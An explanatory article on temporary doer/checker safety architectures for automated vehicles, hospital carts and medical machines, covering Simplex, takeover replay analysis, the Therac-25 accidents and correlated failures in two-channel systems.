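# Temporary Safety Checkers: Using a Doer/Checker Pair During Early Deployment and Removing the Checker Later

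## What a Doer/Checker pair is and why it might be temporary

A Doer/Checker pair divides an automated system into two parts. The doer is the primary controller, which performs the task and may be complex or machine-learned. The checker is a second component, or a person, that watches the doer and can block, stop or override it. Engineers use this arrangement, which some call commander/monitor, in automated vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants. It is useful because they can test a small, simple checker far more thoroughly than a complex doer, and can then rely on the checker for safety.

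The literature mostly treats the checker as permanent. An operator could also use temporary redundancy, installing the checker as a second channel only for the early period, when nobody yet knows how the doer behaves in real use, and planning to remove it once the doer's record seems good enough. Very few papers discuss this under that name, and most of the relevant work comes from neighbouring research on two-channel reliability, safety monitors, statistical confidence from past operation, and automated vehicles.

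### One control cycle of a hospital cart

A hypothetical driverless cart carries meals, linen and medicines along hospital corridors. Its doer is a learned controller that turns camera images and a map into a speed and a steering angle. Its checker is a distance sensor on the front of the cart, with a few lines of logic and a direct connection to the brake.

Suppose the cart's doer and checker both run ten times a second. In each cycle, the doer proposes a motion, such as 1.5 metres per second straight ahead. The checker measures the free distance ahead and compares it with the distance the cart would need to stop. If the brake slows the cart by 1.5 metres per second every second, braking takes 0.75 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). The cart may roll another 0.3 metres because the brake can take two cycles to engage, and the designers add 0.25 metres for error,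 so the limit is 1.3 metres. If the sensor reads 4 metres, the checker passes the command to the motors. If a nurse steps out of a doorway and the reading drops to 1.2 metres, the checker discards the command and applies the brake.

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe the same cycle for an automated car in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The commander combines its sensor data, works out the free space around the car and plans a trajectory through it. The monitor works out its own free space with simpler software and checks only whether the whole trajectory lies inside that space. If it does, the trajectory goes to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, the monitor withholds it and the car switches to a backup system.

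### Terms for success and failure

A demand is one unit of operation, such as a trip or a mile, on which the system can succeed or fail. For the cart, it is one trip between wards. A mishap is the harmful event the operator wants to keep unlikely, here the cart striking a person. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a system fails dangerously on a randomly chosen demand. The doer alone and the doer/checker pair have separate pfds.

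Coverage is the share of the doer's dangerous failures that the checker catches in time. If the doer's probability of failure on demand is *p* and the coverage is *c*, failures get past the checker on a fraction *p*(1 − *c*) of demands. If a cart would hit somebody once in 10,000 trips without a checker, a checker with 90 per cent coverage reduces that to once in 100,000 trips. Removing the checker then multiplies the risk by ten. The formula leaves out accidents that the checker causes. It also treats *c* as a fixed number, although coverage depends on which failures a particular doer makes.

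On any occasion there are four possibilities:

| | The motion passes | The checker steps in |
|---|---|---|
| The doer was behaving safely | Ordinary operation | False intervention |
| The doer was about to cause a mishap | Mishap | Justified intervention, if it comes in time |

It takes judgement to decide whether an intervention was justified, because a justified intervention prevents a mishap, so nobody sees the mishap happen. When the checker brakes the cart for the nurse, the doer might have braked by itself a fifth of a second later.

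False interventions can cause crashes. Mehmed and colleagues give an example in which the monitor draws a coarser outline around an obstacle than the commander does, so a safe trajectory appears to clip it. If the car responds by braking hard in ordinary traffic, the driver behind may run into it. An estimate of the effect of removing the checker therefore has to include any risk the checker adds as well as the risk it reduces.

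### Why the two parts are unequal

The older way to add a second channel is to copy the first. Copies protect against random faults, such as a failed processor. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that they don't protect against a flaw they share. For example, if two identical cart controllers both misclassify a glass door as open corridor, they will give the same command and the cart will drive into the door. The cost of copying also grows with the size of the whole system.

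Diverse driving channels avoid some shared flaws, but they may choose different plans that are both acceptable, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Majority voting therefore does not suit them, according to the survey of designs by Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*.

A checker applies a test rather than producing a second answer to vote on, and the test can be much easier than the task. The computer scientist Lui Sha (2008) gives an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using a fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small wrapper allows the fast program only to rearrange the items in a list, then runs through the list once to check that it is in order. If the fast program is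 late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever is wrong with the fast program, and the slow program guarantees a minimum speed.

Such a clean test is rarely possible in physical control, because often nobody can tell whether a given command is the correct one. Sha's rule for these systems is weaker. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives the rest "the benefit of doubt". The cart's distance sensor works similarly, since it can detect whether there is room to stop but not whether left is the way to the pharmacy.

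### Stopping, or handing over to a backup

The cart's checker can only brake, which is enough because a stationary cart in a corridor is nearly always safe. An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight, so its designers need a backup that can keep it flying. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, by then in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could still stabilise it.

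A backup of that kind takes a lot of work to build because it must be able to do the task. Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had managed to build a backup for self-driving cars that handles all the functions of driving without more or less rebuilding the original software. Their own safety layer only has to bring the car to a safe state. In 2023, *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* described a narrower backup, which takes over only in critical states, where just a few of the possible actions still guarantee that the vehicle can avoid a collision later. Genin, Dietrich and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle, and reported significantly fewer collisions in the demanding simulated scenarios.

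When an operator removes the checker from a temporary pair, the system loses a protection against mishaps. If the checker was a backup controller rather than only a brake, the operator also loses the ability to keep the system running when the doer fails.

### Simplex, an ancestor of the temporary pair

The Simplex architecture began as a solution to a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better process found by its research department, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production. Ordinary redundancy doesn't solve this problem. If three computers vote and an engineer upgrades one, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If the engineer upgrades two and the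 new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture lets an unproven controller run the plant while a trusted one guards it. Its developers divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (which bring damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are everything else. The safety margin is the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap state. The new controller may do whatever its designers like as long as it keeps the plant within bounds. If it doesn't, the safety controller takes over. In one prototype, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and the developers invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. According to the developers, these changes could make control better but never worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in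 *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later demonstrated the architecture on a semiconductor manufacturing process.

The 1995 report also contains the idea of the temporary checker, in a passage about something else. Sha and colleagues write that a new component may at first need built-in safety checks and detailed monitoring, which can slow it down, and that as its risk decreases, "some of the risk mitigation measures at runtime can be reduced accordingly". They give no rule for how far the risk must fall or how to establish that it has. Their upgrade procedure ends with the removal of the old doer, while the safety controller can stay. The new unit first runs on live inputs while the system monitors its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the system switches to the new unit and can delete the old one.

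### A recent experiment with a learned controller

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, applied the scheme with neural networks as doers. They ran the network in one software environment and the safety monitor and safe controller in another, isolated from each other on the same chip, so that a crash or intrusion on the network's side could not reach the monitor or the controller.

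The researchers first tested a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that must swing to keep the pole upright. The doer was a small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, and the safe controller was a standard linear one. Every two milliseconds the monitor computed *xᵀPx*, where *x* lists the two angles and their rates of change and *P* is a matrix the researchers had fitted in advance. When this value is below 1, the safe controller can bring the pole back. When the value passed 1, the safe controller took over, and the network regained control only after the value dropped below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. In the run they show, somebody pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched, and the safe controller recovered it. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to test the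 predicted next state instead of the current one. The researchers left that out for lack of computing time, and say the problem it would prevent never arose in their trials.

The second system, which is similar to the hospital cart, is a wheeled rover with a laser distance sensor (LiDAR) and a camera. It had to drive about 20 metres down a laboratory corridor with two turns and a few obstacles. A network set the rover's speed and turning rate based on three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. The checker used the same LiDAR data to define three zones around the rover. In the outer two, it capped the speed at 1.5 and 1 metres per second. In the innermost, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

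The researchers first ordered the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, to see whether the zones left enough room for braking, and judged that they did. They then ran three kinds of trial:

- In an ordinary run the rover finished the course and the checker never acted. The network could not ask for more than 1 metre per second, so the two speed caps had no effect, and nothing came close enough to trigger a stop.
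- When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond LiDAR reading.
- To imitate a cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, entered the outer zones in the bends and had its speed cut there, and still reached the end without a stop.

Nesti and colleagues recorded no false stops and no missed obstacles, which is good evidence that the mechanism works as its designers intended on hazards they chose. They describe individual runs and do not count failures over many, so their results don't provide a pfd for either doer or a coverage figure for either checker. Three of the seven authors have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that develops the software isolating the two environments.

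### A person as the checker

Many early deployments use a human checker, such as a safety driver in an automated car or an attendant who walks beside the cart with a stop button. People catch things that no distance sensor can. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a driver took over from a car turning right at a junction. Nothing in the car had broken, and its software had correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian, but it failed to predict that she would cross. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 takeovers that companies had reported to the California authorities for 2021. They found that shortcomings of this kind, in equipment working as built, caused five times as many takeovers as faults did.

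A person is also slower than a sensor. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart rolls 15 centimetres between two sensor readings, but 1.5 metres for every second the attendant takes to notice a problem and press the button. Responding is harder still for someone who wasn't watching when the system reached its limits and called them in. Fu and colleagues warn that a driver may then have too little time to take over. Attention also fades, most of all when nothing has happened for weeks. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's self-driving unit went back to two operators per car and added real-time attention monitoring, BTW Media reports. A human checker's coverage therefore changes from hour to hour, while the distance sensor's stays roughly the same as long as the sensor works and the doer's kinds of failure don't change.

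A human checker also has to be paid, and assigning one to every cart cancels the labour that the cart was supposed to save. The pressure to remove a human checker is therefore much stronger than the pressure to remove a sensor. One compromise is to have one person cover several carts. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a parcel-delivery vehicle with an automatic on-board monitor linked to a remote control centre, where a safety operator can take over when needed.

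### What a checker costs

The reason to remove the checker is the burden of keeping it, and parts are often the smallest share of that burden. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the safety functions occupied two of the four processor cores. The researchers also had to divide sensors and ports between the two environments, which complicated design and debugging. Communication between the environments adds a delay, which was negligible for the rover's 100-millisecond cycle. In a system as fast as the pendulum, which has a four-millisecond cycle, the delay can use up a significant part of the time available. The researchers have not yet measured the extra power consumption.

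Any human checker adds staff costs, and so does an automatic checker that needs a person to clear each stop. Needless stops also delay meals and block the corridor, and nurses learn to push the cart aside. Designers can reduce these stops by accepting a thinner safety margin. The rover's side zones were deliberately narrow because the corridor was only about two metres wide and wider zones would have caused many false stops.

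Removing the checker does not recover all of this, because the hospital has already paid for designing it and for the sensors on its existing carts. The hospital can still save on power, maintenance, wages, and sensors for carts it has yet to buy, and avoid delays from false interventions.

### From supervised operation to removal

A temporary pair starts with supervised operation, in which the doer does real work and the checker has full authority over it. This departs from usual practice. Koopman and Wagner (2020) observe in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit on the market is already safe enough for mass production, which may be impossible to show beforehand for machine-learned systems. They propose deploying when expected safety is acceptable though still uncertain, and using feedback from the field to reduce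 the uncertainty quickly. They discuss self-driving cars in general, not removable checkers, but a checker fits their proposal well because it limits harm during the months when the uncertainty is greatest.

Meanwhile, the operator keeps a record of every time the brake comes on. To tell justified interventions from false ones, the hospital needs each record to include the motion the doer proposed, the sensor readings and what happened next. A count of trips and collisions isn't enough for this.

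The next step is to decide whether the record supports running the doer alone. One family of statistical methods ties each stage of deployment to a prediction of trouble-free operation over a limited future period, so that exposure grows only as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) credits Bishop and colleagues with formalizing this approach as "confidence bootstrapping".

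People use "removal", the last step, to mean different things. Taking the checker out means the sensor leaves the cart and nothing replaces it. Switching off its authority means the sensor still measures and records but no longer controls the brake (shadow operation). This avoids needless stops but saves no hardware, and the hospital can reverse it in a minute. Replacing the checker means something else takes over part of its work. When Waymo was preparing driverless trucks, its engineers added layers of redundancy, including redundant braking and steering, for when the safety driver would leave the cab, according to Hardworking Trucks' *Waymo Freightliner set to test autonomous truck*. The record of a truck that loses its human checker and gains a second braking system is weak evidence about a truck that only loses the human.

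In some designs, removing the checker changes how the doer behaves. To reduce false interventions, Mehmed and colleagues have the monitor send its picture of the free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that both consider free. They prove that this eliminates false interventions as long as no more than one part fails at a time, though with some loss of comfort. Without the monitor's data, the commander would choose different trajectories, so the record from the supervised period would not describe how it behaves alone.

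## What supervised operation shows about the doer alone

Suppose the hospital cart makes a million trips with its checker working and never hits anyone. That is good evidence about the cart with a distance sensor connected to its brake, but much weaker evidence about the learned controller alone. If the controller steers at a patient and the sensor stops the cart in time, the trip ends without a collision, just as it does when the controller makes no mistake.

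If the doer fails dangerously once in 100,000 trips (*p* = 0.00001) and the checker catches 99 per cent of those failures (*c* = 0.99), the checker misses a dangerous failure once in 10 million trips (*p*(1 − *c*) = 0.0000001).

| | Doer with checker | Doer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mishap probability per trip | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| Mishaps expected in a million trips | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance of a million trips without a mishap | about 90% | about 1 in 22,000 |

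Supervised operation is therefore likely to produce a clean record, even though the doer alone would hit somebody about ten times. Removing the checker multiplies the mishap probability by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 100 here and would be 1,000 if coverage were 99.9 per cent. A better checker makes a clean record more likely, so the record is weaker evidence about the doer alone.

A statistical forecast based on the supervised record applies to the doer and checker together, not to the doer alone. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further mishap-free operation a past record supports. Their model assumes a constant probability of failure, which they say is certain only if neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Removing the checker changes the vehicle, so the probability of failure can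 no longer be assumed to stay the same.

### The risk that removal adds

Before removal the mishap probability is *p*(1 − *c*), and afterwards it is *p*. The difference is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*) = *pc*

This is the probability that, on a given trip, the doer is about to cause a mishap and the checker prevents it. The hospital can observe it as the rate of justified interventions, which is 9.9 per million trips in the example. The same log that contains no collisions should contain about ten stops that each prevented one. If it contains no such stops, the true rate may still be above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of trips.

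The hospital can calculate the added risk from the rate of justified interventions, without knowing *p* and *c* separately. Imagine another cart whose doer fails about twice as often, 19.8 times per million trips, and whose checker catches only half of the failures. It also has 9.9 justified interventions per million trips, so removing its checker also adds 9.9 mishaps per million trips. However, the first cart's mishap rate rises from 0.1 to 10 per million trips, while the second's rises from 9.9 to 19.8.

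A low rate of justified interventions can mean that the doer is good or that the checker misses most of the doer's failures. Removing the checker adds little risk in either case, but a cart with a bad doer and a nearly useless checker is dangerous both before and after the removal. The failures that the checker misses already cause mishaps during the supervised period, so removing it doesn't add to them. To estimate the risk of the doer alone, the hospital has to add those mishaps to the justified interventions.

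A checker can prevent collisions without making an intervention that can be counted. The checker on Nesti and colleagues' rover could stop it or limit its speed near obstacles, and the lower speed alone may prevent a collision. An attendant who walks beside the cart and waves visitors out of the way has the same effect. With checkers like these, the count of interventions understates the risk that removing the checker would add.

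The checker can also cause mishaps. If it does so on a fraction *f* of trips, removing it changes the risk by *pc* − *f*. Suppose the checker's sudden stops cause porters walking behind the cart to collide with it twice per million trips. Removing the checker then adds a net 7.9 mishaps per million trips instead of 9.9. If *f* is larger than *pc*, the cart is safer without its checker.

A mistaken checker could be fatal in aviation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) discusses Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. If the navigation unit failed undetected, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added hardware and software tests to reduce the risk from such single failures.

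### Sorting interventions by replay

To sort justified stops from false ones, the hospital has to work out what would have happened if the checker had done nothing. For each stop, it needs the doer's proposed motion, the raw sensor readings, the cart's position, speed and acceleration just before the stop, the software versions running, the time the brake took hold, and the later movements of people nearby. It also needs the number of trips, to calculate a rate, and a record of every contact, including light ones and those in which the checker never acted.

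The self-driving car company Waymo has published a worked example. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used simulation to find out which takeovers had prevented a contact:

1. They started a simulated car with the real car's motion just before the takeover, gave it the recorded sensor data, and let the self-driving software continue for a few seconds.
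2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and compared the paths again.

The last step matters because other people had reacted to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never brakes. In the simulation, the software slows the car much more, and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, though a real driver would probably have slowed too.

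For each takeover, the researchers tested the software version that was running at the time. Waymo had since used these takeovers to improve the software, so testing the latest version on them could have made it look better than it was.

The cars were involved in 20 actual contacts, and another 27 occurred only in simulation. One of the 20 happened during a further 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The other 19 happened with an operator on board. Without one, by this estimate, there would have been 46, or about two and a half times as many. Not all of these were failures of the doer. In nearly every event another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake, and some contacts were as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

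More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, partly because Waymo counts every exit from automated mode, whatever the reason. An operator who treated every takeover as justified would overstate the rate of justified interventions a thousandfold. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". They all worked for Waymo, and their models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how they sorted the takeovers.

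### How the sorting can go wrong

Small timing differences can reverse a verdict. The nurse, for example, stepped out 1.2 metres in front of a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second. If the doer had ordered the brake a fifth of a second after the checker did, the cart would have rolled 0.3 metres by then, leaving 0.9. The cart needs 0.75 metres to stop once the brake engages, so it would have stopped 15 centimetres short of her if the brake had engaged immediately. If the brake had taken its full two cycles to engage, the cart would have rolled another 0.3 metres first and hit her at about 0.7 metres per second. The replay also has to assume what the nurse would have done, since she might have stepped back.

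Schwall and colleagues chose models that give one fixed response to each situation because they are transparent and simple. They acknowledge that reaction times vary between drivers and that this variation can affect whether a simulated contact occurs. Using a fixed response can therefore bias the count of prevented collisions. Suppose the cart's checker stopped it 500 times in a million trips, and replay finds that 463 stops were clearly needless, 7 clearly prevented a collision and 30 were close. If each close case had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a collision, a model with one typical reaction might classify all 30 as harmless. The hospital should instead add three expected collisions to the seven. If it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it can only conclude that the checker prevented between 7 and 37 collisions.

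In some cases analysts have to guess what another driver would have done. The only head-on collision in Waymo's data was simulated and involved a car driving the wrong way at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour, because the researchers assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. That assumption seems reasonable, but a different one could have removed the collision from the count.

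The source of the obstacle data also matters. If the cart's distance sensor reports a reflection as an obstacle, and the replay takes its obstacles from that sensor, the false stop will look justified. If the replay uses only what the doer detected, it will leave out a patient the doer missed and won't show the collision. A separate camera recording helps catch both errors.

Sorting takeovers by cause can also mislead. *DRARL* (2025) separates takeovers caused by a poor driving policy from those with other causes, such as rubbish on the road, which makes sense because its purpose is to retrain the policy. A hospital deciding whether to remove the checker has to count both kinds, because without the checker the cart will hit the box whichever part of the doer was at fault.

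### Near misses and human takeovers

Near misses are more common than mishaps, so an operator can learn from them sooner, but somebody has to decide how close counts as a near miss. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies simulated encounters by the shortest time to collision. Zero counts as a crash, up to half a second as a near-crash, and more than two seconds as free of risk. The other vehicle keeps to a fixed path in these simulations, so some of the crashes might have been near misses if its driver had reacted.

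Bishop and colleagues note that safety analysts would typically want "mishap" to include potential accidents, but may have to use serious accidents because only those reliably appear in logs. With a checker in place, this compromise loses much of the evidence about the doer, because the doer's potential accidents are largely the justified interventions, which a log of serious accidents leaves out.

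Takeovers by people are harder to sort than automatic stops because people act on discomfort and expectation as well as on measured distance. A cautious attendant may stop the cart three seconds before any possible contact, and the replay must then predict three seconds of events that never happened. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) presents a related method for testing whether a different driving policy would have avoided a simulated crash. The method restarts the simulation only one reaction time before the crash, because an earlier restart could change the whole course of events.

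A recording made after a takeover is little help in judging how the system would have driven alone, because it shows the person's driving. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of driver-assistance systems, braking peaked on average shortly after the driver intervened and then fell, while steering activity stayed high for several seconds.

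Analysts often resort to video. Fu and colleagues found many of the companies' written takeover reports ambiguous, so they also studied recordings of road tests. An observer watching a recording can imagine what would have happened without the takeover and judge how serious it would have been. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) also uses video to sort takeovers into categories such as braking too late for a sign and drifting out of the lane. In that study, the doer is a remote driver and the checker is a safety driver in the car.

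The errors in these categories would not necessarily have led to collisions. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) counts 183 relevant takeovers in 14,292 kilometres of remote driving in Las Vegas, or one every 78 kilometres. As an estimate of the collisions that removing the safety driver would add, this rate is too high in one respect, since many of the errors might have ended harmlessly. But it is also too low in another, because it excludes takeovers that the researchers attributed to other road users or technical failures, which a car without a safety driver would still encounter.

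An intervention may also fail. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examines takeovers that came before crashes, and in 68 per cent of them the collision followed immediately. The sample includes only crashes, so it cannot show how often takeovers work, but it does show that an operator cannot count every takeover in a dangerous situation as a success.

### The fault that the Therac-20 hid

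A series of radiation therapy accidents in the 1980s showed how a checker can hide a fault that becomes deadly once the checker is removed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and from American and Canadian government records.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one. They kept the hardware protection, in which independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. In effect, the software was the doer, and the circuits and interlocks were its checker.

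AECL designed its next machine, the Therac-25, around the computer. It reused software routines from the Therac-20 but decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection, and relied on software for many of the safety checks. Its safety analysis of March 1983 left out remaining programming errors, partly on the grounds that testing on a simulator and in field use had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. Where the machines in the field had hardware interlocks, their good record came from the software and the interlocks together.

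The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode used about 100 times the beam current because a filter absorbed much of the beam before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired the stronger beam without the filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

A quick correction at the keyboard could cause this. If an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved to the bottom of the screen, the software set the beam for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator went back, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam stayed set for X-rays. The software apparently did not check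 that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

By March 1986, the cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years with its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. That month, the machine paused during a man's treatment, displaying "Malfunction 54" and indicating that he had received too little radiation. It often stopped for minor reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, as usual. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. Three weeks after this accident, the same fault gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who had become quick at correcting entries, until they could reproduce the malfunction. He found that it depended on how fast she typed.

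Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago centre that taught students on a Therac-20, heard about the fault. Since the centre had acquired the machine, its fuses and breakers had tripped when new students used it, sometimes three times in a week, and then not for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the settings triggered the same programming error and blew the fuses. The protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner called the error "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20. Each blown fuse was evidence of a dangerous software fault, but before the Tyler accidents nobody had sorted these events and traced them to it.

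The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses in all. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
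| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | Survived with minor disability and scarring |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000, from AECL's later measurement of the fault | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose; already terminally ill |

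Investigators traced only the two Tyler overdoses to the error that the Therac-20 had hidden. A different software fault explains the second Yakima accident, and nobody could establish which errors caused the other three. The comparison with a temporary checker is also imperfect, because AECL left the interlocks out of a new machine with only partly the same software, rather than removing them from a working machine after a trial period. Leveson and Turner warn that a new system is not safe just because its software has already been used extensively, since safety depends on the system around the software.

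AECL was slow to restore independent protection. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure. It claimed that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one, but AECL didn't install it then. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant. The final repair plan of July 1987 included a position sensor on the turntable and a hardware circuit that, independently of the software, could shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse.

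In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. A fault in that software could disable the backup when the doer needs it.

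## Why a checker's protection depends on the doer it watches

A doer and its checker can fail on the same trip even if they share no software, wiring or sensors, because the same situations may be difficult for both. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail on a trip only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of the doer makes a failure of the checker neither more nor less likely.

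### Easy trips and hard trips

Suppose on 99 per cent of the hospital cart's trips, everyone it meets is standing or walking. On the other 1 per cent, somebody is crouching or lying on the floor. The doer's training included few such people, so it is more likely to misjudge them. The checker's sensor sits at waist height, so its beam can pass over them.

| | Easy trips | Hard trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
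| Share of trips | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that the doer fails dangerously | 0.00001 | 0.01 | about 0.00011 |
| Chance that the checker would miss such a failure | 0.001 | 0.3 | about 0.004 |
| Chance of both | 0.00000001 | 0.003 | about 0.00003 |

The last row assumes that the doer and checker fail independently within each kind of trip. Multiplying their overall failure rates predicts a joint failure on about 0.00000044 of trips, or one in 2.3 million. The true figure is about 0.00003, or one in 33,000, which is nearly 70 times higher.

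The checker's coverage is about 73 per cent because 91 per cent of the doer's failures happen on hard trips, where the checker misses 30 per cent of them. If the failures were spread evenly over all trips, the checker would miss only 0.4 per cent.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work on programs written separately for the same task. The difficulty of a demand is the chance that a program fails on it, if somebody picks the program at random from all those that the development process might have produced. For two channels A and B,

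P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(difficulty for A, difficulty for B)

The covariance is the average product of the two difficulties, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels, and zero if the difficulties are unrelated. For the cart it is about 0.0000296, so it accounts for nearly all the joint failures. It can also be negative. A dark corridor is hard for the cart's cameras but not for a laser sensor, and a pair that met only this kind of difficulty would fail together less often than the product of their average difficulties. To calculate the covariance, an engineer has to know how difficulty varies from demand to demand, which Littlewood and Rushby say is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

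Correlation also reduces the effect of removing the checker. Removing this one multiplies the risk of a collision by 3.7, whereas it would multiply the risk by 250 if the doer and checker failed independently. The increase is smaller because the supervised cart was less safe to begin with than independence would imply.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known evidence against independence comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested the assumption for N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a voter takes the majority answer. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently.

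Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. Virginia produced nine programs and Irvine 18. They ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

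Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given the individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson also counted how often each Virginia program failed on the same input as each Irvine program. These counts show how well one program would have backed up several others. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, or 0.23 per cent.

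| Irvine program | Inputs on which it failed | Version 3 also failed | Share on which version 3 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 | 3% |
| Version 20 | 936 | 325 | 65% |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 52 | 99.5% |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 100% |

Version 3, the same program in every row, would have been an excellent backup for version 22, the least reliable program, but almost useless for version 25, one of the better ones.

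Some of the shared failures came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Three points lie in a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs.

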